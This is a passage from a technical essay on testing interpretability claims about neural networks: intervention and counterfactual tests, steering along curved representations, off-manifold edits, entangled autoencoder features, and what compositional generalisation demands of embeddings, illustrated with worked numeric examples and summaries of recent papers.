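| Observation | Do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

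Researchers can test the counterfactual effect of a particular edit to a network's activations by rerunning the network on exactly the same prompt, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. To say what would have happened if *the refusal variable* had been different, however, they also need a model of what that variable is and what should stay fixed when it changes.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They blame this mostly on the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. A common pattern was generalising from a single set of inputs.

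Researchers can check such generalisations directly by testing them on interventions they haven't yet tried. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats interpretability methods as ways of measuring how a network responds to interventions. Some methods change one component at a time, some change groups of components, and others use gradients to estimate the effects of many small changes. The results amount to a model of the network's responses, which researchers can test in this way.

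Suppose that switching off component A lowers a score by 2 and switching off component B lowers it by 3. If the effects add up, switching off both should lower the score by 5. If it falls by 9 instead, the two components interact, perhaps because each partly makes up for the loss of the other. Errors on held-out interventions can therefore show that an interpretation is wrong, and their pattern may also indicate what is missing. When the errors form a pattern, *Mechanistic Tomography* recommends measuring interactions or curvature next, or describing the network in different coordinates.

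### Whether generalisation excludes the trivial maps

Suppose researchers propose ordinary addition and want to test the map that numbers the 25 pairs on *a* = 4 with *b* = 4. Leaving the input (4, 4) out of the fitting data isn't enough, because a swap that copies *a* from (4, 1) into (1, 4) creates the same combination. If they fit the map on that swap, it could store the answer, 8. Four of the remaining inputs have *a* = 4 and another four have *b* = 4, so 16 swaps create this combination, and the researchers have to withhold all of them.

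If they do, the numbering contains no information about those 16 swaps. Filling them in at random from the nine possible sums would get them all right less than once in a quadrillion attempts. The numbering also has no entry for *a* = 7, just like the table for the network with one unit per pair.

But a trivial map that passes the test still exists. Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers every input, including those that researchers hold out, so anyone who knew the answers could build a map that produced them. Since trivial maps can generalise, requiring generalisation constrains how researchers find a map. They have to fit it on some interventions, fix it, and only then test it on others. If they keep adjusting the map until it passes, they have in effect added the test to the fitting data.

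Under that procedure, trivial maps seem hard to find. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tried to fit the flexible map to an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. With 1,000 training examples, the map scored over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million, it never scored above 55% even on its training examples, although the theorem suggests a perfect map should exist. They found no two inputs with the same activation, so the activations probably did contain the first object's identity, and they think the map was too small to represent such a complicated function.

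A more serious problem is that a flexible map can generalise because the map itself has learned the task. An untrained network may preserve all the information in its input, in which case a powerful map could compute who gave the mango to whom and output an activation that leads to the right name. Sutter and colleagues' maps for untrained models worked on new sentences with familiar names. They failed on new names, but a map fitted on far more names might succeed. A held-out test should therefore include an untrained network as a control, with the same kind of map and amount of data. If the map generalises equally well on both networks, its success is not evidence about what the trained network has learned.

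Even a linear map that generalises perfectly can identify the wrong mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which an intervention changes the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. For a version with addition, suppose a network's activation has four coordinates, (*a*, 0, *a*, *b*), and its later layers ignore the first and output twice the second plus the third and fourth. On ordinary inputs the second coordinate is always 0, so the output is *a* + *b*.

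A researcher who looks only at the first two coordinates can read *a* from their sum, and might try to change *a* by adding equal amounts to both. Setting *a* to 7 on the input (1, 2) adds 3 to each, which turns (1, 0, 1, 2) into (4, 3, 1, 2). The output is 6 + 1 + 2 = 9, which is correct. Setting *a* to 4 on the input (1, 4) gives 8, which is also correct. The intervention works for every value and combination, although on ordinary inputs the network computes its output from the third and fourth coordinates alone.

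Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how causation is defined. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of dormant routes among the assumptions that such studies rely on but often don't state. In the addition example, the researcher could check this by swapping the first two coordinates one at a time between ordinary inputs. Neither swap would change the output, because the later layers ignore the first coordinate and the second is always 0.

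## Changing a quantity beyond the tested range

In the addition examples, we could easily write a 7 because we knew exactly how each network stored its numbers. With a trained network, researchers have to find the number and then work out how the network would represent a larger one.

### A network that counts

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a counting task that contains no numerals. A network reads some demonstration tokens and then a trigger token, and has to produce one response token for each demonstration token, followed by an end token. The quantities ran from 1 to 20, but the training data left out 4, 9, 14 and 17. The researchers trained two kinds of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, which carry a single state from one token to the next. They also trained transformers,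 which can look back at all the earlier tokens.

They considered three programs that a network might be using:

- The up-down program keeps one count, which rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response token. A second variable records the phase, and the program stops when the count returns to 0 in the response phase.
- The up-up program counts the demonstration tokens and the response tokens separately, and stops when the two counts are equal.
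- The context program keeps no running count. At each step it goes back over the whole sequence, scores each demonstration token as +1 and each response token as −1, and adds up the scores.

The researchers compared the programs by using distributed alignment search to look for each program's variables, then swapping their values between sequences. Suppose the base sequence has had two demonstration tokens so far and the source sequence has had one. In the up-down program, copying the source's count into the base changes the base's count from 2 to 1. If two more demonstration tokens follow, the count reaches 3, so the network should produce three response tokens instead of four. A swap succeeded only if the network got every remaining response token and the end token right.

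| Network and task | Map | Up-down: count | Up-down: phase | Up-up: demonstration count | Up-up: response count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens in the two phases | Rotation | 95% | 94% | 48% | 42% |
| LSTM, different tokens in the two phases | Rotation | 99% | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| GRU, same token in both phases | Rotation | 37% | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| GRU, same token in both phases | Any invertible linear map | 99% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

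The first two rows are good evidence for the up-down program. The last row is harder to interpret, because both programs score almost perfectly. A rotation keeps the variables at right angles, but a general linear map doesn't have to, so it can build the up-down count by subtracting one of the up-up counts from the other. A high score with a general linear map is therefore weaker evidence about which program the network uses than a high score with a rotation. The general map still doesn't fit every program. One that tracked progress along an interval of fixed length reached only 72% and 89% on the two tasks.

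The transformers did not keep a running count. Attempts to swap one succeeded only about 13% of the time. When the researchers replaced a transformer's entire first-layer state at a response token with the state from another sequence, in 96% of cases it continued as it would have without the replacement. Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer needs at least as many layers as steps to pass a running count from token to token, and these had two layers. The context program described them better: swaps of a single token's score succeeded 80% of the time, and 94% when filler tokens made it impossible to read the count from a token's position. A range test on such a transformer would have to change how much each token contributes, since no single feature holds the total.

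In the GRUs, swaps of the count became gradually less reliable with larger counts and with larger differences between the old and new counts. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variable graded, and note that people show similar effects when they compare numbers. The cause isn't clear. A sequence of 20 tokens passes through every smaller count, so small numbers were more common both in the networks' training and in the data used to fit the rotation. Fitting the rotation on equal numbers of swaps at every count would help to show which imbalance is responsible.

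These experiments aren't a full range test. The swaps used counts from 1 to 20, and the researchers limited the tokens that followed to keep the total at or below 20. Even the quantities left out of training weren't new values of the count, because a network that had never stopped at 17 still passed through 17 whenever it counted to 20. For a range test, researchers could fit the rotation on counts up to 15 and then write 18, which the network can already reach, or 25, which it never reached in training.

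### Why a straight push leaves a circle

Writing 25 into the state might be fairly easy in these recurrent networks. In a two-dimensional projection of one GRU, the state moves along a line as the demonstration tokens arrive, so a researcher could extend the line. But many quantities in language models lie on curves, which may be harder to extend.

Suppose a model stores the seven weekdays evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). A researcher who has studied only these two days subtracts Monday from Tuesday to get a steering vector for "one day later", (−0.38, 0.78), and adds it repeatedly, starting from Monday.

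| Steps from Monday | Right answer | Distance from the centre | Angle | Nearest day by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday | 1.00 | 51° | Tuesday |
| 2 | Wednesday | 1.58 | 81° | Wednesday |
| 3 | Thursday | 2.35 | 93° | Wednesday |
| 4 | Friday | 3.17 | 99° | Wednesday |
| 7 | Monday | 5.71 | 107° | Wednesday |

The angle never exceeds 116 degrees, however many steps the researcher takes. Wednesday is at 103 degrees and Thursday at 154, so Wednesday remains the nearest day, while the activation keeps moving away from the circle.

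To follow the circle, the researcher has to rotate the activation instead. Each step changes (*x*, *y*) to (0.62*x* − 0.78*y*, 0.78*x* + 0.62*y*). Starting from Monday, three steps lead to Thursday and seven lead back to Monday, and the distance from the centre is always 1.

A straight path between two known days also leaves the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre. The later layers of the circle network in the addition example used only the angle, so the shorter distance wouldn't affect them, but a trained network may respond to distance too.

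*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares curved and straight paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged its activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days of the week and the months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve for days of the week, the model's answer went through the days in order, but when they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

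They also measured how much the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, the difference was on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line. They then searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the ordinary way. The paths they found were closer to the fitted curve than the straight line was, although the match was much looser for ages than for the other three tasks.

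### Beliefs, numbers and line lengths

Pushing activations in a straight line can also change something the researchers meant to leave alone. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution's mean and spread. With the spread held at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. The researchers pushed the activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions had become much more spread out. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve instead, the predicted mean reached 500 and the spread stayed close to 100.

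An even mixture of the two original bell curves would also have a mean of 500, but a spread of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. A researcher who checked only the mean would consider the straight push a success.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise each mean. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs of means but got worse further along the curve. When they used all the probes to choose a steering direction that changed along the way, the spread stayed steady only from roughly 300 to 500. Knowing a direction that works near one mean may therefore be little help in choosing how to steer further away.

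Models' representations of ordinary whole numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models store the numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of *a* itself and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle with a period of 10 depends only on its last digit. They call the shape a helix because, as *a* increases, it moves along a line while going round the circles.

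To test the helix, the researchers gave each model an addition problem, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, and measured how much the score for the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, one of the three models, the score rose by up to 7.21. Copying the real activation for the new number raised it by up to 8.34, and using a standard summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the standard summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the models may store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

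Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers they had left out of the fit also fit the helix, which is encouraging for interpolation. Extending the helix past 99 is riskier. All four periods divide 100, so 107 has the same position as 7 on every circle, and only the linear part distinguishes them. When the researchers looked at GPT-J's activations for numbers up to 360, the largest pattern of variation had a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. If a researcher extended the helix to 107 and the intervention failed, the failure would probably reflect a problem with the extended helix rather than with GPT-J's understanding of 107.

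A linear probe can predict a quantity almost perfectly even when the model doesn't represent that quantity along a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the current line. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between giving each count its own direction, which would use too many dimensions, and putting all counts along a single direction, which would make them too hard to tell apart.

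Researchers changed the model's character count at the end of a 42-character line by subtracting the average activation for that count and adding the average for another. Editing only six dimensions of the activation was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Each average came from real text, so the edit moved between known points on the curve that represents the count. The method can't be used for a count that never occurs in the data, because there is no average to add.

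The features that represent the character count respond to wider ranges of counts as the count rises, so the model seems to represent high counts less precisely. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes features in other models whose responses also peak at particular positions instead of rising steadily. A range test for such a quantity should allow larger errors at larger values, provided researchers set the allowance in advance.

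Following a curve requires more prior knowledge than pushing along a line. In the weekday experiment, the researchers had to know which activations belonged to which day and that the days form a cycle. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed shape. The method reliably moved a model to the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than other methods' only when there were fewer possible answers. Even a well-fitted curve stops at the last value used to fit it, and researchers have to guess whether it continues, bends or closes beyond that point.

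### States the network never produces

The main objection to the range test is that a network may fail it even if it has the variable. A network's ordinary activations occupy a limited region, often called a manifold, such as the circle of weekdays. An intervention can push the activation into an off-manifold state, which no ordinary input would produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so their output may be wrong. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15.

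Combining ordinary values can also produce an activation outside the ordinary range. Suppose the ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the rightmost point, (1, 0), and the vertical coordinate from the top point, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues proved that some such swap will leave the manifold of ordinary activations unless that manifold is a box lined up with the coordinates. They also found measurable departures in practice with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

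A departure can be harmless if the later computation doesn't depend on it. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and *Wv* = 0, then adding *v* doesn't change the result, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output. Whether such an edit is acceptable depends on the claim, since it could still mislead someone studying the individual multiplications inside *W*.

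A departure can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three hidden units, which outputs 0 when negative:

- *u*₁ = 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- *u*₂ = *h*₂ − 0.5
- *u*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

The network chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than 0. Its ordinary activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on *u*₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on *u*₂. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which turn on nothing. No ordinary activation turns on *u*₃.

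A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, but *u*₁ and *u*₂ are off and *u*₃ has turned on, with a value of 0.5. The intervention worked through a pathway that the network never uses to recognise A.

The same edit can have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context value pushes the output towards a third class, C. On ordinary activations, no context value below 1 is enough to produce C. After the edit, any value above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts below 0.75 would miss this effect.

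The objection therefore applies to successes as well as failures. Grant, Han and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions depart from ordinary activations and test the interventions in different contexts. Researchers can also check whether an intervention activates units that are normally inactive.

### Keeping interventions close to ordinary activations

Grant, Han and colleagues also propose a correction, using a training penalty from Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, which compares how different networks represent information. Suppose a swap should leave one variable at *u* and another at *w*. The researchers collect ordinary activations that have both values and average them to get a target, *t*. While fitting the alignment map, they penalise the difference between the edited activation *ĥ* and the target:

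penalty = ½‖*ĥ* − *t*‖² − ½cos(*ĥ*, *t*).

The first part of the penalty measures the distance between the two activations, and the second is lower when they point in the same direction. The researchers multiply the penalty by an adjustable weight and add it to the usual measure of whether the output is right. In an existing experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight brought the edited activations closer to ordinary ones without reducing accuracy.

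They then tried a version of the penalty limited to the dimensions assigned to the variables. On artificial data with two variables, a measure of the departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. They also fitted maps on one group of classes and tested them on another group with the same two variables, which comes closer to a range test. Maps fitted with the penalty did better than maps fitted only on the outputs. Across these experiments, differences in departure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group.

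That is decent evidence that staying close to ordinary activations helps an interpretation generalise, but the setting was very simple. Grant, Han and colleagues point out that a smaller departure doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

The correction also needs ordinary activations with the target value, which is a particular problem for the range test because beyond a certain point there may be none. Another possible safeguard, moving the edited activation back to the nearest ordinary one, would be worse. If the ordinary values run from 0 to 4, this would change an edited value of 7 to 4, and the researchers would no longer be testing 7.

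When an input contains the new value, researchers can use it to find out why an intervention failed. For example, GPT-J reads every whole number up to 361 as a single token, so it has an ordinary activation for 107. Suppose researchers extend the helix to 107 and write the result into the model, but the intervention fails. If copying the helix's coordinates from a prompt that contains 107 works, they extended the helix incorrectly. If copying the coordinates also fails but copying the whole activation works, the helix covers only part of the variable. If the model also gets ordinary sums with 107 wrong, the problem may have nothing to do with the feature.

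These checks aren't available when no input contains the value. A failure then shows that the intervention doesn't work at that value, which limits how researchers can use the feature, but it is only weak evidence that the network lacks the variable within its ordinary range.

### Concepts with natural limits

Some concepts have no values outside a certain range. There is no eighth day of the week, for example, so a model doesn't fail by not representing one. The range test allows for this by using only values that the proposed algorithm permits. For days of the week, researchers could fit a circle on five of the days and try to write the other two. They could also check that rotating by ten days has the same effect as rotating by three, because the week has seven days.

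The right limit on a quantity may depend on the stage of the computation. Llama adds in base 10 even for cyclic concepts such as days of the week, so a feature for an intermediate sum might need to represent 10 even though the final answer must be one of seven days.

The position of an object in a confined space has a different kind of limit. In another experiment, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* uses a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position always lies between −1.2 and 0.6, so setting it to 2 would not be a fair test. Researchers could instead fit the curve on the middle of the valley and write positions near the ends. But the network stores the wall at one end and the goal near the other as neighbouring activations. Someone looking only at the activations might mistake the valley for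 a loop, and an edit that overshot the goal could land near the wall, much as the circle network treated 7 as 2.

The limit of 20 in the counting task comes from training. Whole numbers have no such limit, so a feature that works up to 20 but fails at 25 isn't a variable for number in general. "Count up to 20" may still be an accurate label, and a useful one for predicting the network's behaviour on its usual task if researchers set the limit before seeing the failure.

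The test's requirements are less clear for a concept like refusal. A model that already refuses every request can't refuse more often, so it isn't a failure if strengthening the refusal feature leaves the refusal rate unchanged. There is also no agreed meaning for a refusal feature at 15 times its usual strength. Researchers could give it one by predicting, for instance, that a stronger setting makes the model refuse milder requests. Without such a prediction, the range test has no correct result to compare against if the model starts to produce gibberish.

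## Changing two variables at once

The recombination test uses only familiar values, so researchers don't have to guess how a network would represent a new one. The test is difficult because an edit to one variable has to leave the others unchanged. Researchers can't tell from a steering experiment whether it does if they measure only the concept they were trying to change.

Aaron Mueller and colleagues measured several concepts at once in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025). Editing one concept usually affected others, but the effects of two edits combined in an almost perfectly predictable way.

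### Four known concepts

The researchers wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with known values of four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). These values can be combined in 48 ways. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They used the grammar to generate 382,884 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

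The researchers used the training sentences to fit sparse autoencoders to the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and fitted probes for comparison. By choosing which sentences to include, they could set the correlation between positive sentiment and science anywhere from 0 to 1. In the terms of the recombination test, they varied S, the set of pairs used to find the features, and held the network fixed.

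Most methods, including probes trained with the right labels, got worse at separating two concepts once the correlation between them passed 0.5. In theory, a couple of sentences that break the pattern are enough to separate them.

The autoencoder features looked good when judged by what they responded to. Most responded to only one concept, and a simple probe could recover all four concepts from the full set. The main defect was that each concept was spread over many features, so a probe given only some of them kept improving noticeably until it had at least ten. Given these results, one would expect turning up a feature to change only its own concept.

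To check, Mueller and colleagues took each value, such as past tense, and found the feature that influenced it most. They then set that feature to five times its highest level on the training sentences and used linear probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept.

In one of their examples, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about buying a box of pencils. With the science feature turned up, it wrote about a little girl born with a rare genetic disorder. The story had moved towards science, as intended, but had also become much sadder.

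### Independence, selectivity and disjointness

Let Δ(*i* → *j*) be the change in the last-layer probe's score for value *j* when the researchers steer the feature for value *i*. Mueller and colleagues define two scores:

selectivity of *i* = |Δ(*i* → *i*)| / Σⱼ |Δ(*i* → *j*)|

independence of *i* = |Δ(*i* → *i*)| / Σⱼ |Δ(*j* → *i*)|

Selectivity is high when the feature for past tense changes little except tense. Independence is high when the features for other concepts have little effect on past tense. Both sums exclude the other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less negative.

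Disjointness concerns two edits made together. It holds when their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects:

Δ(*i* and *j* → *i*) = Δ(*i* → *i*) + Δ(*j* → *i*)

The researchers predicted the joint effect from this formula and used R² to score the prediction against the observed effect. The table gives the average independence and selectivity for three kinds of autoencoder, and the lowest R² across the two models and two target concepts. The ReLU and Top-K versions differ in how they keep features at zero, and the sparse shift version learns from differences between pairs of activations.

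| Autoencoder and correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Lowest R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Sparse shift, 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
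| Sparse shift, 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. That total covers seven to nine other values, so each changes by about half as much as the target on average. A single shift from present to past also counts twice, once for each tense. The spillover is therefore less severe than the total implies, but it is still large. A few features were much more selective, and the best one in Pythia had a selectivity of 2.74.

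Raising the correlation between concepts in the autoencoders' training data from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference overall, so the spillover can't come mainly from that correlation.

The researchers fitted the sparse shift autoencoders to the last layer, where the probes also read the effects. With no layers in between, a linear probe's raw scores have to add, so an R² of 1.00 is guaranteed. The other autoencoders edit a middle layer, and half the network lies between the edit and the probe, so their R² scores of 0.93 and above are a real finding about the models.

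The probes are also a stand-in for what the model would write. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, so the spillover isn't simply due to probes confusing tense with sentiment. But setting a feature to five times its maximum puts the activation well outside the ordinary range, where the probes may not be reliable, so some of the spillover could come from the strength of the edits.

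### Effects that add but still spill over

Effects can combine neatly even when the features are entangled. Suppose an activation has two coordinates: a tense score, which is above zero for past and below zero for present, and a sentiment score, which is above zero for positive and below zero for negative. An autoencoder finds a "past" feature that adds (4, 2) and a "positive" feature that adds (1, 5).

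| Edit | Change in tense score | Change in sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Past feature | +4 | +2 |
| Positive feature | +1 | +5 |
| Both features | +5 | +7 |

The third row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the features are perfectly disjoint. But turning up the past feature on a sentence like "The food is awful", at (−2, −1), moves the activation to (2, 1), which is past and positive. The researcher wanted the sentence to become past tense and stay negative.

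The recombination test needs something like selectivity, because the other variable has to stay unchanged, and disjointness is no substitute. The selectivity also has to hold in every context. A past-tense feature that works on neutral sentences but has no effect on positive ones would fail the test on positive sentences, and an average over all sentences could hide the failure.

Disjointness isn't necessary either, at least if researchers measure it on the model's answer. Suppose a model has perfect variables for the number of pens and the price of a pen. Four pens at 2 dollars cost 8 dollars. Adding a pen raises the total by 2, and adding a dollar to the price raises it by 4, but doing both raises it by 7 rather than 6, because five pens at 3 dollars cost 15. The effects shouldn't add, because the algorithm multiplies the two variables.

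Disjointness does offer a way to repair the features. Since the effects add, the researcher can look for a combination of the two edits in which the unwanted parts cancel. Here, 1.11 times the past feature minus 0.44 times the positive feature adds (4, 0), up to rounding. This moves the complaint to (2, −1), where it is still a complaint. As in the AND network, the clean variable already existed, but it was not one of the listed features.

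Mueller and colleagues interpret disjointness more strongly, as a sign that the features act on separate subspaces. The formula doesn't establish that, because if the later layers are roughly linear, the effects of even two pushes in the same direction will add up.

These experiments also don't test recombination, because the researchers didn't withhold any pair of values when they compared steering at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Even at 0.9, some sentences break the pattern. The experiments do show that features can fail at the easier task of changing one familiar concept without disturbing another.

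### What recombination demands of a representation

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) assumes that a system already handles new combinations and derives what its representations must look like, instead of testing features taken from a trained model.

Their systems have an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear readout for each concept. In CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, the readouts can come from text. The embedding of the phrase "a photo of a cat" serves as a cat detector for images. Uselis and colleagues make three demands:

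- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some point in the embedding space gets that combination from the readouts.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all the combinations.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

Transferability implies divisibility, but divisibility is still useful because it sets a minimum number of dimensions for the embedding. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines can cut a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions aren't enough. In general, *k* concepts need at least *k* dimensions, however many values each has.

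The main result covers *k* concepts with two values each, and readouts trained by gradient descent on the standard loss for classification. If all three demands hold, the embedding of a combination *c* must be a sum with one part for each concept,

*z*(*c*) = *u*₁(*c*₁) + *u*₂(*c*₂) + … + *u*ₖ(*c*ₖ),

and the steps between values, *u*ᵢ(1) − *u*ᵢ(0), must be perpendicular for different concepts.

The proposition holds under either of two rules about which training sets are permitted. The first permits every set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half of all combinations. The second permits only sets of *k* + 1, containing one anchor combination and the *k* combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With six concepts there are 64 combinations, so a training set has 33 of them under the first rule and 7 under the second.

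A small example shows why the steps have to be perpendicular. Suppose an encoder places a blue circle at (0, 0), a blue square at (2, 0), a red circle at (1.5, 2) and a red square at (3.5, 2). These embeddings are a sum of parts, since changing a circle to a square adds (2, 0) and changing blue to red adds (1.5, 2), but the two steps aren't perpendicular.

We train a readout for shape on every image except the red circle. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two shapes, which is the vertical line halfway between the blue circle and the blue square, where the first coordinate is 1. The red circle's first coordinate is 1.5, so the readout classifies it as a square. If we leave out the red square instead, the boundary tilts and the readout classifies all four images correctly, so whether it transfers depends on which image was missing.

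If being red adds (0, 2) instead, the boundary is the vertical line at 1 whichever image we leave out, and the readout is always right.

The general proof uses the same fact about gradient descent. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which crosses the shortest line between the classes at a right angle. In a training set with an anchor and its neighbours, only one example differs from the anchor in shape, so that example must lie on the edge of the margin. By stability, the boundary for shape is the same for every anchor. Each image is the only one of its shape in the training set for some anchor, so all the squares lie on one edge of the margin and all the circles on the other, whatever their colour.

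Uselis and colleagues then compare neighbouring anchors and show that the shortest line between the classes always joins two images that differ only in shape. The step from circle to square is therefore the same everywhere, which makes each embedding a sum of parts. Changing the colour never moves an image towards or away from the shape boundary, so the colour step must be perpendicular to the shape step.

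Embeddings like this lie at the corners of a box, which would be ideal for the recombination test. Adding the circle-to-square step to the embedding of a red circle gives exactly the embedding of a red square. The edit can't produce an off-manifold state or disturb the colour readout. This is the exception that Grant, Han and colleagues allowed for in their proof about swaps.

Conversely, in this setting, if the embeddings are sums of parts with perpendicular steps, readouts trained on any permitted set will be correct in every case and agree with one another.

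### How close image models come

Uselis and colleagues measured how far existing models are from this ideal. They tested pretrained encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from images and text, and from the DINO family, which learns from images alone. They used three sets of images with known concepts. One set, dSprites, contains simple figures that vary in shape, colour, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

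The average embedding of all the images that contain a square served as the estimate of what "square" contributes. The estimated parts for each image were then added up, and R² measured how much of the variation in the embeddings these sums explained. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, while a random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42.

They first removed information unrelated to the concepts and rescaled the embeddings so that no direction could dominate the score. In an invented example, embeddings with no information about one of two concepts scored 0.991 before the rescaling and 0.564 after it. A real score of about 0.5 may therefore mean that the sum captures one concept well and another not at all.

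The steps between values were closer to perpendicular. The researchers measured the absolute cosine of the angle between directions, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. Directions for different concepts averaged 0.09 to 0.12, and directions for values of the same concept averaged 0.53 to 0.55. In an encoder with random weights, directions for different concepts averaged 0.32, so training seems to have made them closer to perpendicular. But random directions in a large space are already nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the size of some of these embeddings, two random directions would average about 0.03.

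In a further experiment, the researchers trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets, the encoders whose embeddings were closer to a sum of parts tended to do better on the new combinations. The trend persisted when the researchers changed the share of combinations used for training, though it flattened where most models were close to perfect. The theory predicts this trend, but it would also appear if better-trained models simply had embeddings closer to a sum of parts and also did better on new combinations.

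The "requires" in the paper's title applies only to an idealised setting in which the readouts are linear. If the original readout is a small network, everything before its last layer counts as part of the encoder, so the theory describes only the representation that the last layer receives. A variable in the middle of a language model, with many nonlinear layers after it, could be represented in another form.

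The result depends heavily on stability, which no real system meets exactly. Without it, readouts can classify every combination perfectly even when the embeddings are far from a sum of parts, because each embedding only has to fall inside the right region. In some constructed cases with perfect classification, R² was as low as 0.32. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying an approximate version. They also keep the encoder fixed while they retrain the readouts, whereas developers normally train an encoder once, on a single dataset.

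A list of concepts also leaves out how objects are related. A cat on a person and a person on a cat contain the same objects, so an encoder could meet all three requirements and still fail to distinguish them.

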